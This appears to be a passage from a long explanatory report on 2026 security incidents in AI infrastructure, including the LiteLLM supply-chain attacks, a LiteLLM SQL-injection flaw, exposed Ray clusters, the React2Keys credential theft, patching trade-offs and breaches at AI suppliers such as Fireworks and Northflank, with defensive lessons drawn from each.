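Python programmers usually install LiteLLM as a package from PyPI, a public registry like the npm registry that Cline used. Companies that run the gateway often install it as a Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run. The March attack affected only the PyPI package, but the October attack affected both.

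### March: a tampered security scanner

The first attack started with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. On March 19, 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP used aqua-bot, an account for Aqua's automated jobs, to publish a tampered version of Trivy, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to the tampered code, so a project that requested an older version by its label could receive the malicious one instead. Requesting a file by its hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, is safer because changing the file changes the hash.

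It is less clear how TeamPCP kept its access to Aqua's systems. Aqua apparently replaced some of its exposed credentials but missed others, which left the attackers a way back in. The attack on LiteLLM may not have depended on the credentials Aqua missed, though, because a single download of Trivy while the tampered version was the newest would have been enough.

LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its build system, the machines that automatically test its code and package each release. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* points out that the build system always installed the newest version of Trivy and never checked its hash. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), adds that every step of the build ran in one shared environment. The company kept its long-lived credentials for publishing releases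 there, where any program could read them, including Trivy, which needed access to the code but not to the PyPI password.

At 10:39 UTC on March 24, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed soon after by version 1.82.8. Early evidence suggested that they had bypassed the build system and uploaded both packages directly, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The source code on GitHub was clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. The packages stole cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and secrets in environment variables. Datadog Security Labs also lists cryptocurrency wallets and users' command history.

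The malware was discovered because a bug made it use up all the memory on the computer of a user named McMahon, who traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the finding, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

LiteLLM says the packages were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, while Snyk says about three hours. LiteLLM's advice to users covered anyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, a longer window than either estimate. The official Docker image was safe because LiteLLM built it from a fixed list of component versions, which did not include the malicious packages.

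In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. The number of organisations where someone used a stolen credential is likely to be lower. Australian police have since charged two men over their alleged membership of TeamPCP, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

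### The rebuilt release process

LiteLLM stopped publishing new versions for a week, replaced its exposed credentials and brought in Mandiant, Google's incident-response team. It also rebuilt its release process. Dholakia explains in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that security scans now run in their own environment. The release process moved to a separate repository, GitHub's term for a project's store of files.

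The company also replaced its permanent credential for publishing on PyPI with Trusted Publishing, under which PyPI accepts releases from one specified automated job and gives that job a short-lived credential. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images too, so that customers could check where the images came from.

These changes would probably have prevented the March attack, since a tampered scanner would have found no publishing credentials to steal.

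### The key that stayed valid

On May 27, 2026, someone at LiteLLM uploaded a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to the company's own copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents that write code and propose changes on GitHub. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), staff quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the upload and decided which exposed keys to revoke. The master key was one of them, but nobody revoked it.

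Jensen and Wang link to the overwritten version in their report, which suggests that it was still online in October.

The attacker used the key on October 10, 136 days after LiteLLM published it. They may have found it in May and waited, or come across the old file months later. Revoking the key in May would have stopped them in either case.

Like Cline, the company knew about the leak and had already decided to cancel the key. Testing the old key afterwards, which takes a minute or two, would have caught the mistake.

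### An owner's token in an experimental system

The Agent Platform needed a GitHub credential so that its agents could propose changes to code. LiteLLM used a token with unrestricted permissions from the account of the person who owned the company's GitHub organisation. Once the attacker had copied the token from the platform, they could read and change every repository the company had. LiteLLM could instead have created a service account, a separate account for a program, and allowed it only to propose changes to a few repositories.

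The owner's login required multi-factor authentication, but this did not help. GitHub issues this type of token after the person has passed the second check, so whoever holds the token can skip that check. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but not when the request uses such a token. The thief who stole a Paradox.ai developer's login cookie could have skipped the second check in much the same way.

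With a restricted service account, the attacker could still have submitted malicious code, and a reviewer might have accepted it, but the attacker could not have changed the rules about who reviews it.

Jensen and Wang call the Agent Platform an experimental project. Dholakia and Jaffer had called it the company's "biggest bet yet" in *May Townhall Updates*. Both descriptions may be fair, but the platform was a poor place for the most powerful credential in LiteLLM's GitHub organisation.

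### Eleven days of access

The attacker then added automated jobs to LiteLLM's internal repositories that collected the secrets available to the build system and sent them out. This gave the attacker GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers who could approve changes, and tokens for several other internal systems. On those systems, the attacker mostly looked for keys to AI models.

LiteLLM learned from the March attack that leaving long-lived credentials in its build system was dangerous, and it set a goal of keeping fewer secrets there. Its new release process no longer needed a PyPI password, but in October automated jobs could still access engineers' personal tokens.

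Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran*, found that the secret-stealing jobs ran 11 days before the malicious release, which means they ran on the day the attacker got in. LiteLLM had those 11 days to notice the jobs and stop the attack. An alert whenever someone adds a job that reads secrets might have been enough, but a busy software company adds many legitimate jobs, and staff can get used to ignoring such alerts, much as METR's staff did with spurious error messages.

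The attacker already had an owner's token but wanted the engineers' tokens as well. Jensen and Wang think the attacker was trying to avoid attention. With several identities, the attacker could propose a change from one account and approve it from another, which looks like normal work in GitHub's logs.

### How the attacker got a release approved

LiteLLM's release repository determined which code went into each new version. The attacker tried to change it so that the next release would use code from a malicious repository. This failed at first because only a few people could approve changes there, and the attacker could not get approval.

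That restriction on merging (adding a proposed change to the main code) was the only one in the chain that stopped the attacker, and only briefly. They used the owner's token to switch it off and then made the change directly, which was riskier for them because it left conspicuous entries in the logs.

The attacker still had to release the new version. Normally, an authorised engineer at LiteLLM starts a release and a special account approves it. That account works only from a physical device in the company's office, so a remote attacker with stolen tokens could not have used it. But earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that it could publish bug fixes more often, and any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

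The relaxed rule was meant to involve two people, but GitHub could only check that the approval came from two accounts, so one person with two stolen tokens met the requirement.

The original rule might not have been enough either. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it. That would have created another conspicuous log entry, but LiteLLM had not reacted to the entries about the merging restriction in time to stop the release. An approval rule restrains an owner only if that owner cannot change it alone. For instance, LiteLLM could have required a second owner's consent to change the rule, or kept the final approval in a system outside GitHub.

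### October 21

The timeline below combines Jensen and Wang's report with the more exact upload times in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean account of the attack. All times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | Malicious version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear, including the one labelled "latest" |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of the release |
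| 13:23 | The PyPI version becomes unavailable |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker images |
| About 16:10 | By this time, the attacker is testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials |
| 20:30 | LiteLLM announces that it has contained the incident |

The package was available on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the Docker images for 2 hours and 34 minutes. Removing the images took longer because it was not yet 6 am in California when LiteLLM learned of the attack, and colleagues had to wake the people who had access to the Docker registry. Access is harder to steal when few people have it, but at least one of them has to be reachable at any hour.

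The malware collected far more than LiteLLM's own keys. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists passwords saved in browsers, SSH keys, tokens for AI programming tools, and credentials for Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud services. The malware also took the provider keys from the gateway's database. LiteLLM therefore told users to replace every credential an affected machine could reach. Before installing a clean version, users also had to delete the malicious files the bad version had left behind.

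Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin. Probably far fewer organisations were affected, because automated build systems often download the same package many times a day. Some downloads may also have gone to security companies and copies of the registry. When Martin's article appeared on October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach resulting from the release.

However, within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was using the stolen credentials to check which of Amazon's AI models the accounts could access. Wiz noted that this fits the usual pattern of LLMjacking.

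By then, the last malicious image had been offline for nearly two hours. Taking the software down prevented new infections but did not revoke credentials the malware had already sent out. A user in California who installed the package at 5 am and started work at 9 had very little time to revoke their Amazon credentials before the tests began.

The malicious version reached users who requested the newest version of LiteLLM, or specifically chose 1.107.0, during those few hours. It did not affect users who had set their systems to stay on an earlier version, or LiteLLM's separate release for paying enterprise customers.

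### What a valid signature proves

The malicious Docker image had a valid signature from LiteLLM because, as LiteLLM acknowledges, its own release process "built, signed and published" the altered version. A customer who checked the signature before installing the image would have found nothing wrong.

A valid signature therefore does not prove that the code is safe or that the key's owner meant to sign it. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* now says only that checking a signature "identifies who signed the image".

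Signatures are still useful against other attacks. A thief who steals the password to a Docker registry can upload their own image, but they can't produce the right signature without the signing key, so customers who check signatures will reject the image. Dholakia and Jaff had this kind of theft in mind when they announced in March that they planned to sign releases, and it resembles what had just happened to them on PyPI.

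LiteLLM replaced its signing key on October 23, but signatures made with the old key still pass verification, including the one on the malicious image. LiteLLM therefore tells customers to trust the old key only for images published before the October 21 release. A company whose automated check accepts the old key regardless of the image's publication date would still accept the malicious image if a copy remained in the company's own storage.

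Since November 15, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key, so a thief has no permanent signing key to copy. Each time the release job runs, it identifies itself to Sigstore, a public signing service, and receives a short-lived certificate that names that exact job. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. A signature from any other job fails the check.

The new method would probably not have stopped the October attack, though. The attacker ran LiteLLM's real release job after changing where it got its code, so Sigstore would have issued a genuine certificate. If someone had been watching the public log at 4:40 a.m., it might have helped LiteLLM notice the unplanned release sooner.

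### Why the March changes were not enough

LiteLLM's changes after March protected the credentials used to publish a release, but not the GitHub accounts that controlled the release process. Anyone with the owner's token could change the rules of that process. LiteLLM had put a copy of the token in the Agent Platform, which the isolated environments and short-lived PyPI credentials did not protect.

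The changes made the attack harder. In March, stolen publishing credentials were enough to upload a malicious package directly. In October, the attacker had to alter the release repository, switch off a restriction and get approval from a second account. Each step gave LiteLLM another chance to notice, but the company learned of the attack only after the release was public.

LiteLLM's response in October was broader. It removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it knew was safe, and began revoking all tokens for its internal systems and outside suppliers. Jensen and Wang write that the incident shows the danger of "failing to rotate a potentially exposed key". However, a new master key would not have helped unless LiteLLM also revoked the old one.

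It is less clear whether revoking the key would have kept LiteLLM safe for good, since the attacker might have found another way in, especially to such a valuable target. But every later step that Jensen and Wang describe depended on access gained through that key, and revoking it would have taken far less work than the other measures.

LiteLLM's users could not have revoked its master key, but they could have waited before installing new versions. After the March attack, LiteLLM planned such a waiting period for the outside packages it uses. A one-day delay would have protected users from both malicious releases, which LiteLLM and PyPI removed within hours. It would work less well against malware that stays hidden for weeks, and if everyone waited, fewer people could discover a bad release early. Waiting also leaves known flaws open for longer, so a company needs a way to install urgent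 security patches without the usual delay.

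## Late and missing patches: LiteLLM, Ray and React2Shell

In April 2026, a month after attackers slipped malware into LiteLLM, users of the gateway urgently needed to install a new version. A flaw, CVE-2026-42208, let strangers read the gateway's database without logging in.

LiteLLM checks the key on each request by looking it up in its database. As GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) explains, LiteLLM put the caller's text straight into the database command, which left the lookup open to SQL injection. A caller could send text that began like a key and continued with a command, and the database would run that command. Because the flaw was in the key check, an attacker didn't need a valid key.

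Besides the provider keys, the database holds the keys that applications use at the gateway, including the master key. It sometimes also holds the gateway's own settings. Clark (2026) points out in *CVE-2026-42208*, an analysis for Sysdig, that the flaw exposed all of these to attackers. On some gateways, the settings include the key that decrypts the provider keys.

LiteLLM learned of the flaw through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security problems. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had the flaw, and version 1.83.7 fixed it.

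### The first 36 hours

On Friday, April 24, at 16:17 UTC, the flaw appeared in GitHub's global advisory database, which many automated tools check to warn developers. Sysdig recorded the first attack on Sunday at 04:24, 36 hours and seven minutes later. The attacker made 17 attempts in 21 minutes, all aimed at the three tables most likely to contain secrets. When one attempt failed because a table's name contained capital letters, they corrected the name and tried again. Clark infers that they had read LiteLLM's public code or had help from a language model. Sysdig saw no sign that they obtained a working key.

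A company that installs patches once a week at a fixed hour would probably not have patched before attacks began, 36 hours after the warning. If the warning arrives at a random moment, the wait until the next patching slot is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 168 hours. The probability that the wait is longer than 36 hours is (168 − 36)/168, or about 79%. If many companies patch weekly, with their slots spread evenly over the week, about 79% of their installations will still be unpatched when attacks begin.

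The calculation assumes that the patch is ready when the warning appears, that every company sees the warning, and that the patch installs without trouble in the next slot. It also assumes that attacks begin everywhere at 36 hours. An unpatched server may escape a breach, since attackers still have to find it, and they can't reach a gateway that accepts connections only from inside the company.

The time to the first recorded attack depends heavily on the starting point used. LiteLLM had published the advisory on its own GitHub page on Monday, April 20, about 127 hours before that attack.

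| Time between patching slots | Still unpatched after 36 hours | Still unpatched after 127 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0% | 0% |
| 3 days | 50% | 0% |
| 7 days | 79% | 24% |
| 30 days | 95% | 82% |

Someone who watched LiteLLM's own page therefore had more than three times as long to react as someone who relied on the global database. But attackers can watch that page too, and Sysdig sees only the systems it monitors, so the real first attack may have come earlier.

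The weekend also made things worse than in the random-time model. The warning entered the global database on Friday evening in much of Europe, and the attack came before Monday. A European company that patched every working day, but only during office hours, would have been too late.

Companies that could not upgrade at once could use a stopgap from LiteLLM's maintainers, reported by SC Media, which turns off error logging so that attackers can't reach the faulty database command. Clark recommends keeping AI gateways off the open internet, which would have protected them from outside attackers even before anyone knew about the flaw.

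Version 1.83.7 still had another flaw, CVE-2026-59822, which affected versions before 1.84.0. It let callers with a made-up token use tools connected to the gateway through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to other software. Wiz ran decoy servers for 90 days and saw attackers get in with single-character tokens, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). Attackers also installed cryptocurrency-mining software on the decoys through CVE-2026-42271, an older flaw that 1.83.7 had fixed and that required a valid LiteLLM key. Version 1.84.0 also fixed another way around LiteLLM's login, CVE-2026-48710, which worked only on certain configurations.

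### What a patch leaves behind

Suppose an attacker copies a company's provider keys on Sunday and the company upgrades LiteLLM on Tuesday. The new version blocks the next attempt, but the attacker can still use the copied keys directly with the AI providers until someone revokes them.

Clark therefore advises owners to replace every key and provider credential on any gateway that was reachable from the internet while it ran a vulnerable version, even if they find no evidence of theft. Clark also advises checking providers' bills for requests from unfamiliar addresses. Replacing the keys can take much longer than the upgrade, because every application that uses the gateway needs a new one, so an owner might install only the patch.

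An intruder may also have left a way back in. The attacker at METR added an SSH key to the researcher's server, and the React2Keys attacker did the same on a much larger scale. A patch doesn't remove the key or any program the intruder installed.

### Ray's disputed flaw

Some flaws never get a patch because the software's maker does not accept that they are flaws. Ray spreads AI work over a cluster of machines and runs any program a user submits as a job. Until late 2025, Ray had no login of its own, so anyone who could reach its control page could submit a job.

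In November 2023 this behaviour was listed as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, called the five reported problems bugs rather than vulnerabilities in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed the other four but not this one. The public record, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), is still labelled "disputed" and includes Anyscale's position that Ray is meant only for strictly controlled networks.

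Anyscale had a reasonable case, because Ray's purpose is to run other people's code and a firewall is the natural way to keep strangers out, as it would have been for DeepSeek's database. But many users did not put Ray behind a firewall, and they had no patch to install because Anyscale saw nothing to fix. A company could run the newest version of Ray, pass every check for outdated software and still let anyone on the internet run programs on its machines.

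The security company Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had taken over thousands of exposed Ray servers, where they mined cryptocurrency and stole secrets. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign by different attackers, which Oligo found in November 2025. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. The 230,000 figure includes decoys, and Oligo confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or already taken over.

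The attackers submitted jobs to Ray as a legitimate user would, then used Ray's scheduling to run their software on every machine in a cluster. They used only about 60% of the processing power to avoid attention, and hid their use of graphics processors from Ray's monitoring. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers then used the captured clusters to search for more victims.

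The intruders mainly mined cryptocurrency, but they also took database passwords, and one server gave them access to 240 gigabytes of a company's source code, models and datasets. Intruders who are satisfied with mining may not take the most valuable thing on a server. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the intruders could have stolen the models found on some machines, but do not report that they did.

Ray has since added a login. Version 2.52.0, released in November 2025, can require a token with every request. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, said users would have to opt out of the login, but in August 2026 they still had to switch it on. Anyscale says it is working towards making the login the default. The login being off by default had its own CVE number, but the CVE programme withdrew it. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), an entry in the US government's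 database of flaws, the default was not a valid vulnerability under Ray's security model.

Another Ray flaw shows why a trusted network is hard to define. Many developers run Ray on their own laptops, where outsiders cannot connect to it directly. But the developer's browser can connect to it, and the browser also loads pages from strangers. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains that a malicious page or advert could use Firefox or Safari to send commands to Ray, which ran them on the laptop. Version 2.52.0 fixed this as well. The token login is a second barrier, because a malicious page cannot read the token.

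### React2Keys

The largest theft came through a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, rather than in AI software. Many sites use React through another toolkit called Next.js. In December 2025, React's developers released a patch for React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182), a flaw with the highest possible severity score, 10.0, that let anyone run code on a vulnerable web server with a single request.

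Attackers looked for AI keys from the start. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025), published that same month, reported that intruders who entered servers through the flaw tried to collect OpenAI keys. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* described a later campaign that compromised at least 766 machines. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (April 2026) reported that another attacker's server held logs of more than 900 successful break-ins, along with credentials for AI providers.

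*React2Keys*, by the security company CloudSEK, covers a far bigger campaign that used the same flaw. The attacker stole more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 servers, which CloudSEK linked to more than 400 organisations. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) dates the main run to November 9–19, 2026, about 11 months after the patch. CloudSEK had gained access to the attacker's systems and recovered a log of 1.9 million lines. This is better evidence than an outside estimate, although some of the stolen credentials may no longer have worked.

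The attacker checked six certificate transparency logs every three minutes for new websites. METR suspects that its own attacker found the researcher's server through the same kind of log. A new site could come under attack within minutes of going online. Anyone who builds a server from an old template and plans to patch it at the weekend may be too late, even if the company's other servers are up to date.

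Once inside, the attacker's software searched the server's settings and files for anything that looked like a credential. It used what it found to open databases and copy private code, and in one case it took everything in a company's central store of secrets. Faisal (2026), in *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Gemini keys among the stolen credentials. The software ranked credentials by how much money they were likely worth, then tested the most valuable first.

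The victims paid for at least some of the AI and computing that the attacker used. According to IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026), the attacker stole login tokens for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and ran AI requests on the victims' subscriptions. The attacker also used stolen credentials to get into an Amazon cloud account and ran part of the scanning for new victims there. Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, says the victims paid for most of the AI and computing.

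AI helped the attacker work through so many servers, but the age of the flaw mattered more. Even a company that patched once a month would have had about 11 chances to fix it. The same toolkit also tried a set of WordPress flaws, but automation helped little there because only 4 of the 2,939 sites it scanned were vulnerable.

### How AI shortens the time from patch to attack

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They can compare the code before and after the change, work out what was wrong, and write a request that exploits the old version. This used to take a skilled person hours or days. An AI model can identify the flaw and draft an attack much faster, and for many patches at once. LiteLLM says that with AI agents, a public patch can give attackers "an immediate blueprint".

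Clark told SC Media that attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a flaw in 2025 and now take hours. Clark's example was a single case, and Sysdig sells tools for detecting attacks in progress. Hanah-Marie Darley of the AI security company Geordie AI disagreed in the same article, saying that fast exploitation was nothing new and that what had changed was how precisely the attacker targeted LiteLLM's keys.

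Clark's suggestion that a model helped write the LiteLLM attack is plausible, but the recorded requests do not prove it. The advisory named the faulty part and the code was public, so a competent person could have written the attack by hand in an afternoon. The general trend is easier to believe than this explanation of one attack, because AI models are now good at reading code changes.

AI also increases the number of patches. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, cited both effects when it changed its patching rules in June 2026: AI is finding more flaws, and attackers are exploiting them faster. A company then has more patches to install and less time for each, so it has to choose which to install first.

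### Deadlines and private fixes

CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In June, CISA (2026) issued a directive that makes federal agencies fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and lets them put off the others. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the strictest tier gives agencies three days to fix certain listed flaws that attackers can exploit automatically. Agencies must also check whether an intruder has already used the flaw on the system.

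Three days is a short deadline by current standards. Paubox reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. It also puts the median time for a full fix at 43 days, nearly 29 times the 36 hours in the LiteLLM case. But very few flaws need to be fixed within three days. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% fell into the three-day tier, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade.

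CISA adds a flaw to the list only after it has evidence of attacks, so listings come late. CISA listed the LiteLLM flaw on May 8 with a deadline of May 11, according to NVD. An agency that waited for the listing and patched on the deadline would have done so 15 days after the first recorded attack. CISA added the Ray laptop flaw on August 17, almost nine months after the patch. The list is useful for catching patches an organisation has missed, but the owner of an internet-facing gateway should not wait for it.

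To give its users a head start, LiteLLM now releases fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing the patch and the advisory. It planned to do this for the worst findings from a recent review by the security company Trail of Bits, and to release most of the other fixes directly to the public.

A head start of a few days probably helps those who get it, because they can upgrade before anyone outside can study the change. But the more organisations receive the private fix, the more likely an attacker is to get a copy and compare it with the old version. Meanwhile, users outside the registry stay vulnerable without knowing it. Someone else may also find the same flaw, which becomes more likely as AI makes searching for flaws easier. A long embargo would therefore be much harder to justify than a short one.

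### The cost of haste

Installing a patch quickly can also break a working system. In November 2026, the US National Security Agency had an outage that the director of national intelligence attributed to patching, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Organisations were rushing at the time to fix flaws that AI had found.

An outage of this kind interrupts service without exposing secrets, and is usually easier to reverse than a theft. A hospital or an airline may still reasonably fear the outage more. Updating immediately can also install malware, as happened with LiteLLM's malicious releases.

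A waiting period suits most updates, since few contain an urgent security fix. For a severe flaw in an internet-facing server, a company can install the patch on one machine, watch it for an hour, then update the rest. It should keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails. If waiting even an hour seems too risky, the company can disconnect the server from the internet, which stops outside attacks immediately but means a planned outage.

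### Why AI servers are hard to patch

AI software changes unusually fast. LiteLLM went from version 1.83 in April 2026 to 1.107 in October, about one new numbered version a week. An AI application typically depends on dozens of such packages, and a new version of one may not work with the current versions of the others. Developers therefore "pin" their packages, keeping each at a version they know works.

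Pinning protects against a malicious new release, but it also keeps old flaws in place. Saglam advises Ray users to look for outdated versions in lists of pinned packages, in the templates they use to build servers, and in notebooks (interactive programming sessions) that researchers leave running for months. Checking only the main servers would miss all of these. Software makers can help by adding security fixes to older versions. LiteLLM did this for part of its fix for CVE-2026-48710, so users could install that part without months of unrelated changes.

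Graphics processors also make patching harder. The driver, which lets the operating system use the processor, has to be compatible with the libraries that rely on it, and those libraries have to be compatible with the program that runs the model. A security update to the driver may therefore require changes to the libraries and the program. To install it, the owner usually has to stop every program that uses the processor, and often restart the machine.

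For a website, this is only a nuisance, because the owner can update one server while the others handle visitors. But the machines in a large training run typically work in step, so stopping one can halt them all. The run can resume from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, but any work since then is lost.

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an A100, an older Nvidia processor popular for AI, at $3–4 an hour. At that price, stopping 1,000 of them for three hours costs $9,000–12,000, and stopping 100,000 costs about $1 million. Weekly three-hour stops would take only 1.8% of the running time, but a team racing to finish a model may still put them off until the end of a run that can take months.

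The team can reduce the danger by patching at a checkpoint and blocking outside access to the training machines until then. A firewall and a login do not remove the flaw, but an attacker then needs another way in before they can use it. The gateway and the website have to accept requests from more places, but they are much easier to update within hours. Many owners of Ray clusters had left the machines that are hardest to patch open to the whole internet.

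## Customer secrets held by AI suppliers

A company that patches every server on time can still lose its secrets, because its suppliers keep copies of them. A service that tests AI applications needs a key to each customer's model, and a hosting company needs its customers' database passwords to start their programs. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) listed nine such suppliers that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and added three more in early November.

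### Braintrust and OpenCode

Braintrust, which helps companies test and monitor their AI applications, stored customers' keys for AI providers. On May 4, 2026, it discovered that intruders had entered one of its AWS accounts and might have copied those keys. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, Braintrust locked the account and emailed customers the next day, asking them to replace their stored provider keys and listing signs of the intrusion to look for. SecurityWeek reports that Braintrust had confirmed one affected customer and that three others had noticed sudden rises in their AI usage.

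OpenCode makes an AI programming agent. Like an AI gateway, its Console service lets a team share access to AI models without giving each member the provider's key. On the night of October 16, an intruder entered an old Console system that OpenCode was shutting down. In *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, Poireault (2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had saved keys for outside providers. OpenCode emailed them the next morning and alerted the providers. Those users had to replace every provider key in their workspace, including any that a colleague had added.

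OpenCode said users who did not get the email were unaffected. The security company Safeguard advised those users to review their keys anyway, which was sensible because a supplier's first count of the damage can be too low.

### Fireworks and its customers

Fireworks runs open-weight AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it found that someone was using its internal credentials. Fireworks said in its first notice that the intruder had reached API keys and tokens that a limited number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. It had no evidence at the time that the intruder had reached customers' datasets or models.

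A month later, on November 9, a second notice added account and billing records to the known losses and, for a few customers, datasets and unfinished model weights (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Some of these losses came from a second break-in on October 24, when the attacker got in through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Fireworks notified the affected customers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The company has not explained how the attacker first got its credentials.

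By default, Fireworks does not keep the prompts and answers that pass through its models. It found no evidence that anyone had read that traffic, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the second notice. But a promise not to keep prompts does not cover the datasets and keys that customers store with a supplier.

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, had sent Fireworks transcripts of its users' AI chats. Fireworks' models classified them for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the dates:

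- On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers had accessed a small set of data. Notion found only artificial test data in it.
- Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning, and deleted its data there on November 4.
- On November 6, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have customer data after all. It confirmed the final dataset on November 8.
- On November 9, Notion contacted the affected customers, who made up less than 1% of its workspaces.

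Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where, though the text of a chat can identify its author. Notion told customers to replace any password or key they had pasted into a chat. That advice came 34 days after Fireworks first noticed an intruder and 16 days after the second break-in. Notion's own systems were never breached. Deleting the data on November 4 did not remove the copies the attackers already had.

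Cursor, which makes a code editor, had given Fireworks a key that could only read one storage area, in line with the principle of least privilege. But that area held records of coding agents' work, and a few of them contained working credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker used these credentials to enter some of the company's business tools and found more credentials there. On October 29, the attacker used one of those to put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store from which Cursor's users install add-ons. Up to 5,000 users may have received one before Cursor removed them about 11 hours later.

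Uber had built a separate cloud environment for the same supplier. David reports that an attacker used the supplier's valid credentials to read driver's licence data there, and that Uber's alerts never went off.

### Why encryption did not protect Northflank's customers

Northflank hosts other companies' programs and databases. Its customers store API keys and passwords there as environment variables.

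On October 30, 2026, at 11:43 UTC, Northflank received a threat alert from Wiz. Northflank's engineers reviewed it within a minute and first changed their network rules at 12:02. At 13:40, Northflank (2026) told customers on its status page to replace their environment variables immediately. Eighteen minutes later, it told them to "assume all environment variables have been decrypted". By 15:12, several customers had confirmed that someone had used their AI keys. Customers had to replace the secrets attached to single programs, those in shared groups and those that applied everywhere. Northflank had not disclosed how the attackers got in or how many customers they affected, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026).

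A careful customer would have had little reason to avoid Northflank before the breach. The company's *Security* page at the time described disks encrypted with Google Cloud's keys and an outside audit (SOC 2 Type 2) that tested the company's controls over an extended period.

Disk encryption protects data from someone who steals the disk or copies its raw contents, but a running machine decrypts the disk for its own programs. Northflank also has to give each customer's program its secrets in readable form, because the program can't log in to a database with an encrypted password. So at least one Northflank service must be able to decrypt customers' secrets, and an intruder who takes over that service can read them, as with envelope encryption.

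Northflank has not explained how its customers' secrets were decrypted, but Railway, another hosting company, has described a similar breach in detail. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, trace it from October 20, when an attacker used an unknown flaw to read files on a machine that built customers' programs. One file contained a credential meant only for finishing builds, but an internal system that scheduled builds also accepted it. That system stored the variables passed to other customers' builds. The attacker also copied Railway's source code, which helped them find further weaknesses. They decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000.

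A hosting company has to decrypt secrets, but it can restrict each server to decrypting the secrets of the program it is starting. It can also raise an alarm when one server requests far more secrets than usual. Railway's first alarm came from unusual requests to its store of finished builds, six and a half hours after the attacker got in.

### What to replace first

Suppose the insurance company hosts its assistant with a supplier like Northflank and receives the same warning. It may have dozens of secrets to replace. Cursor replaced its exposed credentials "highest risk first", and for the insurer that order might be:

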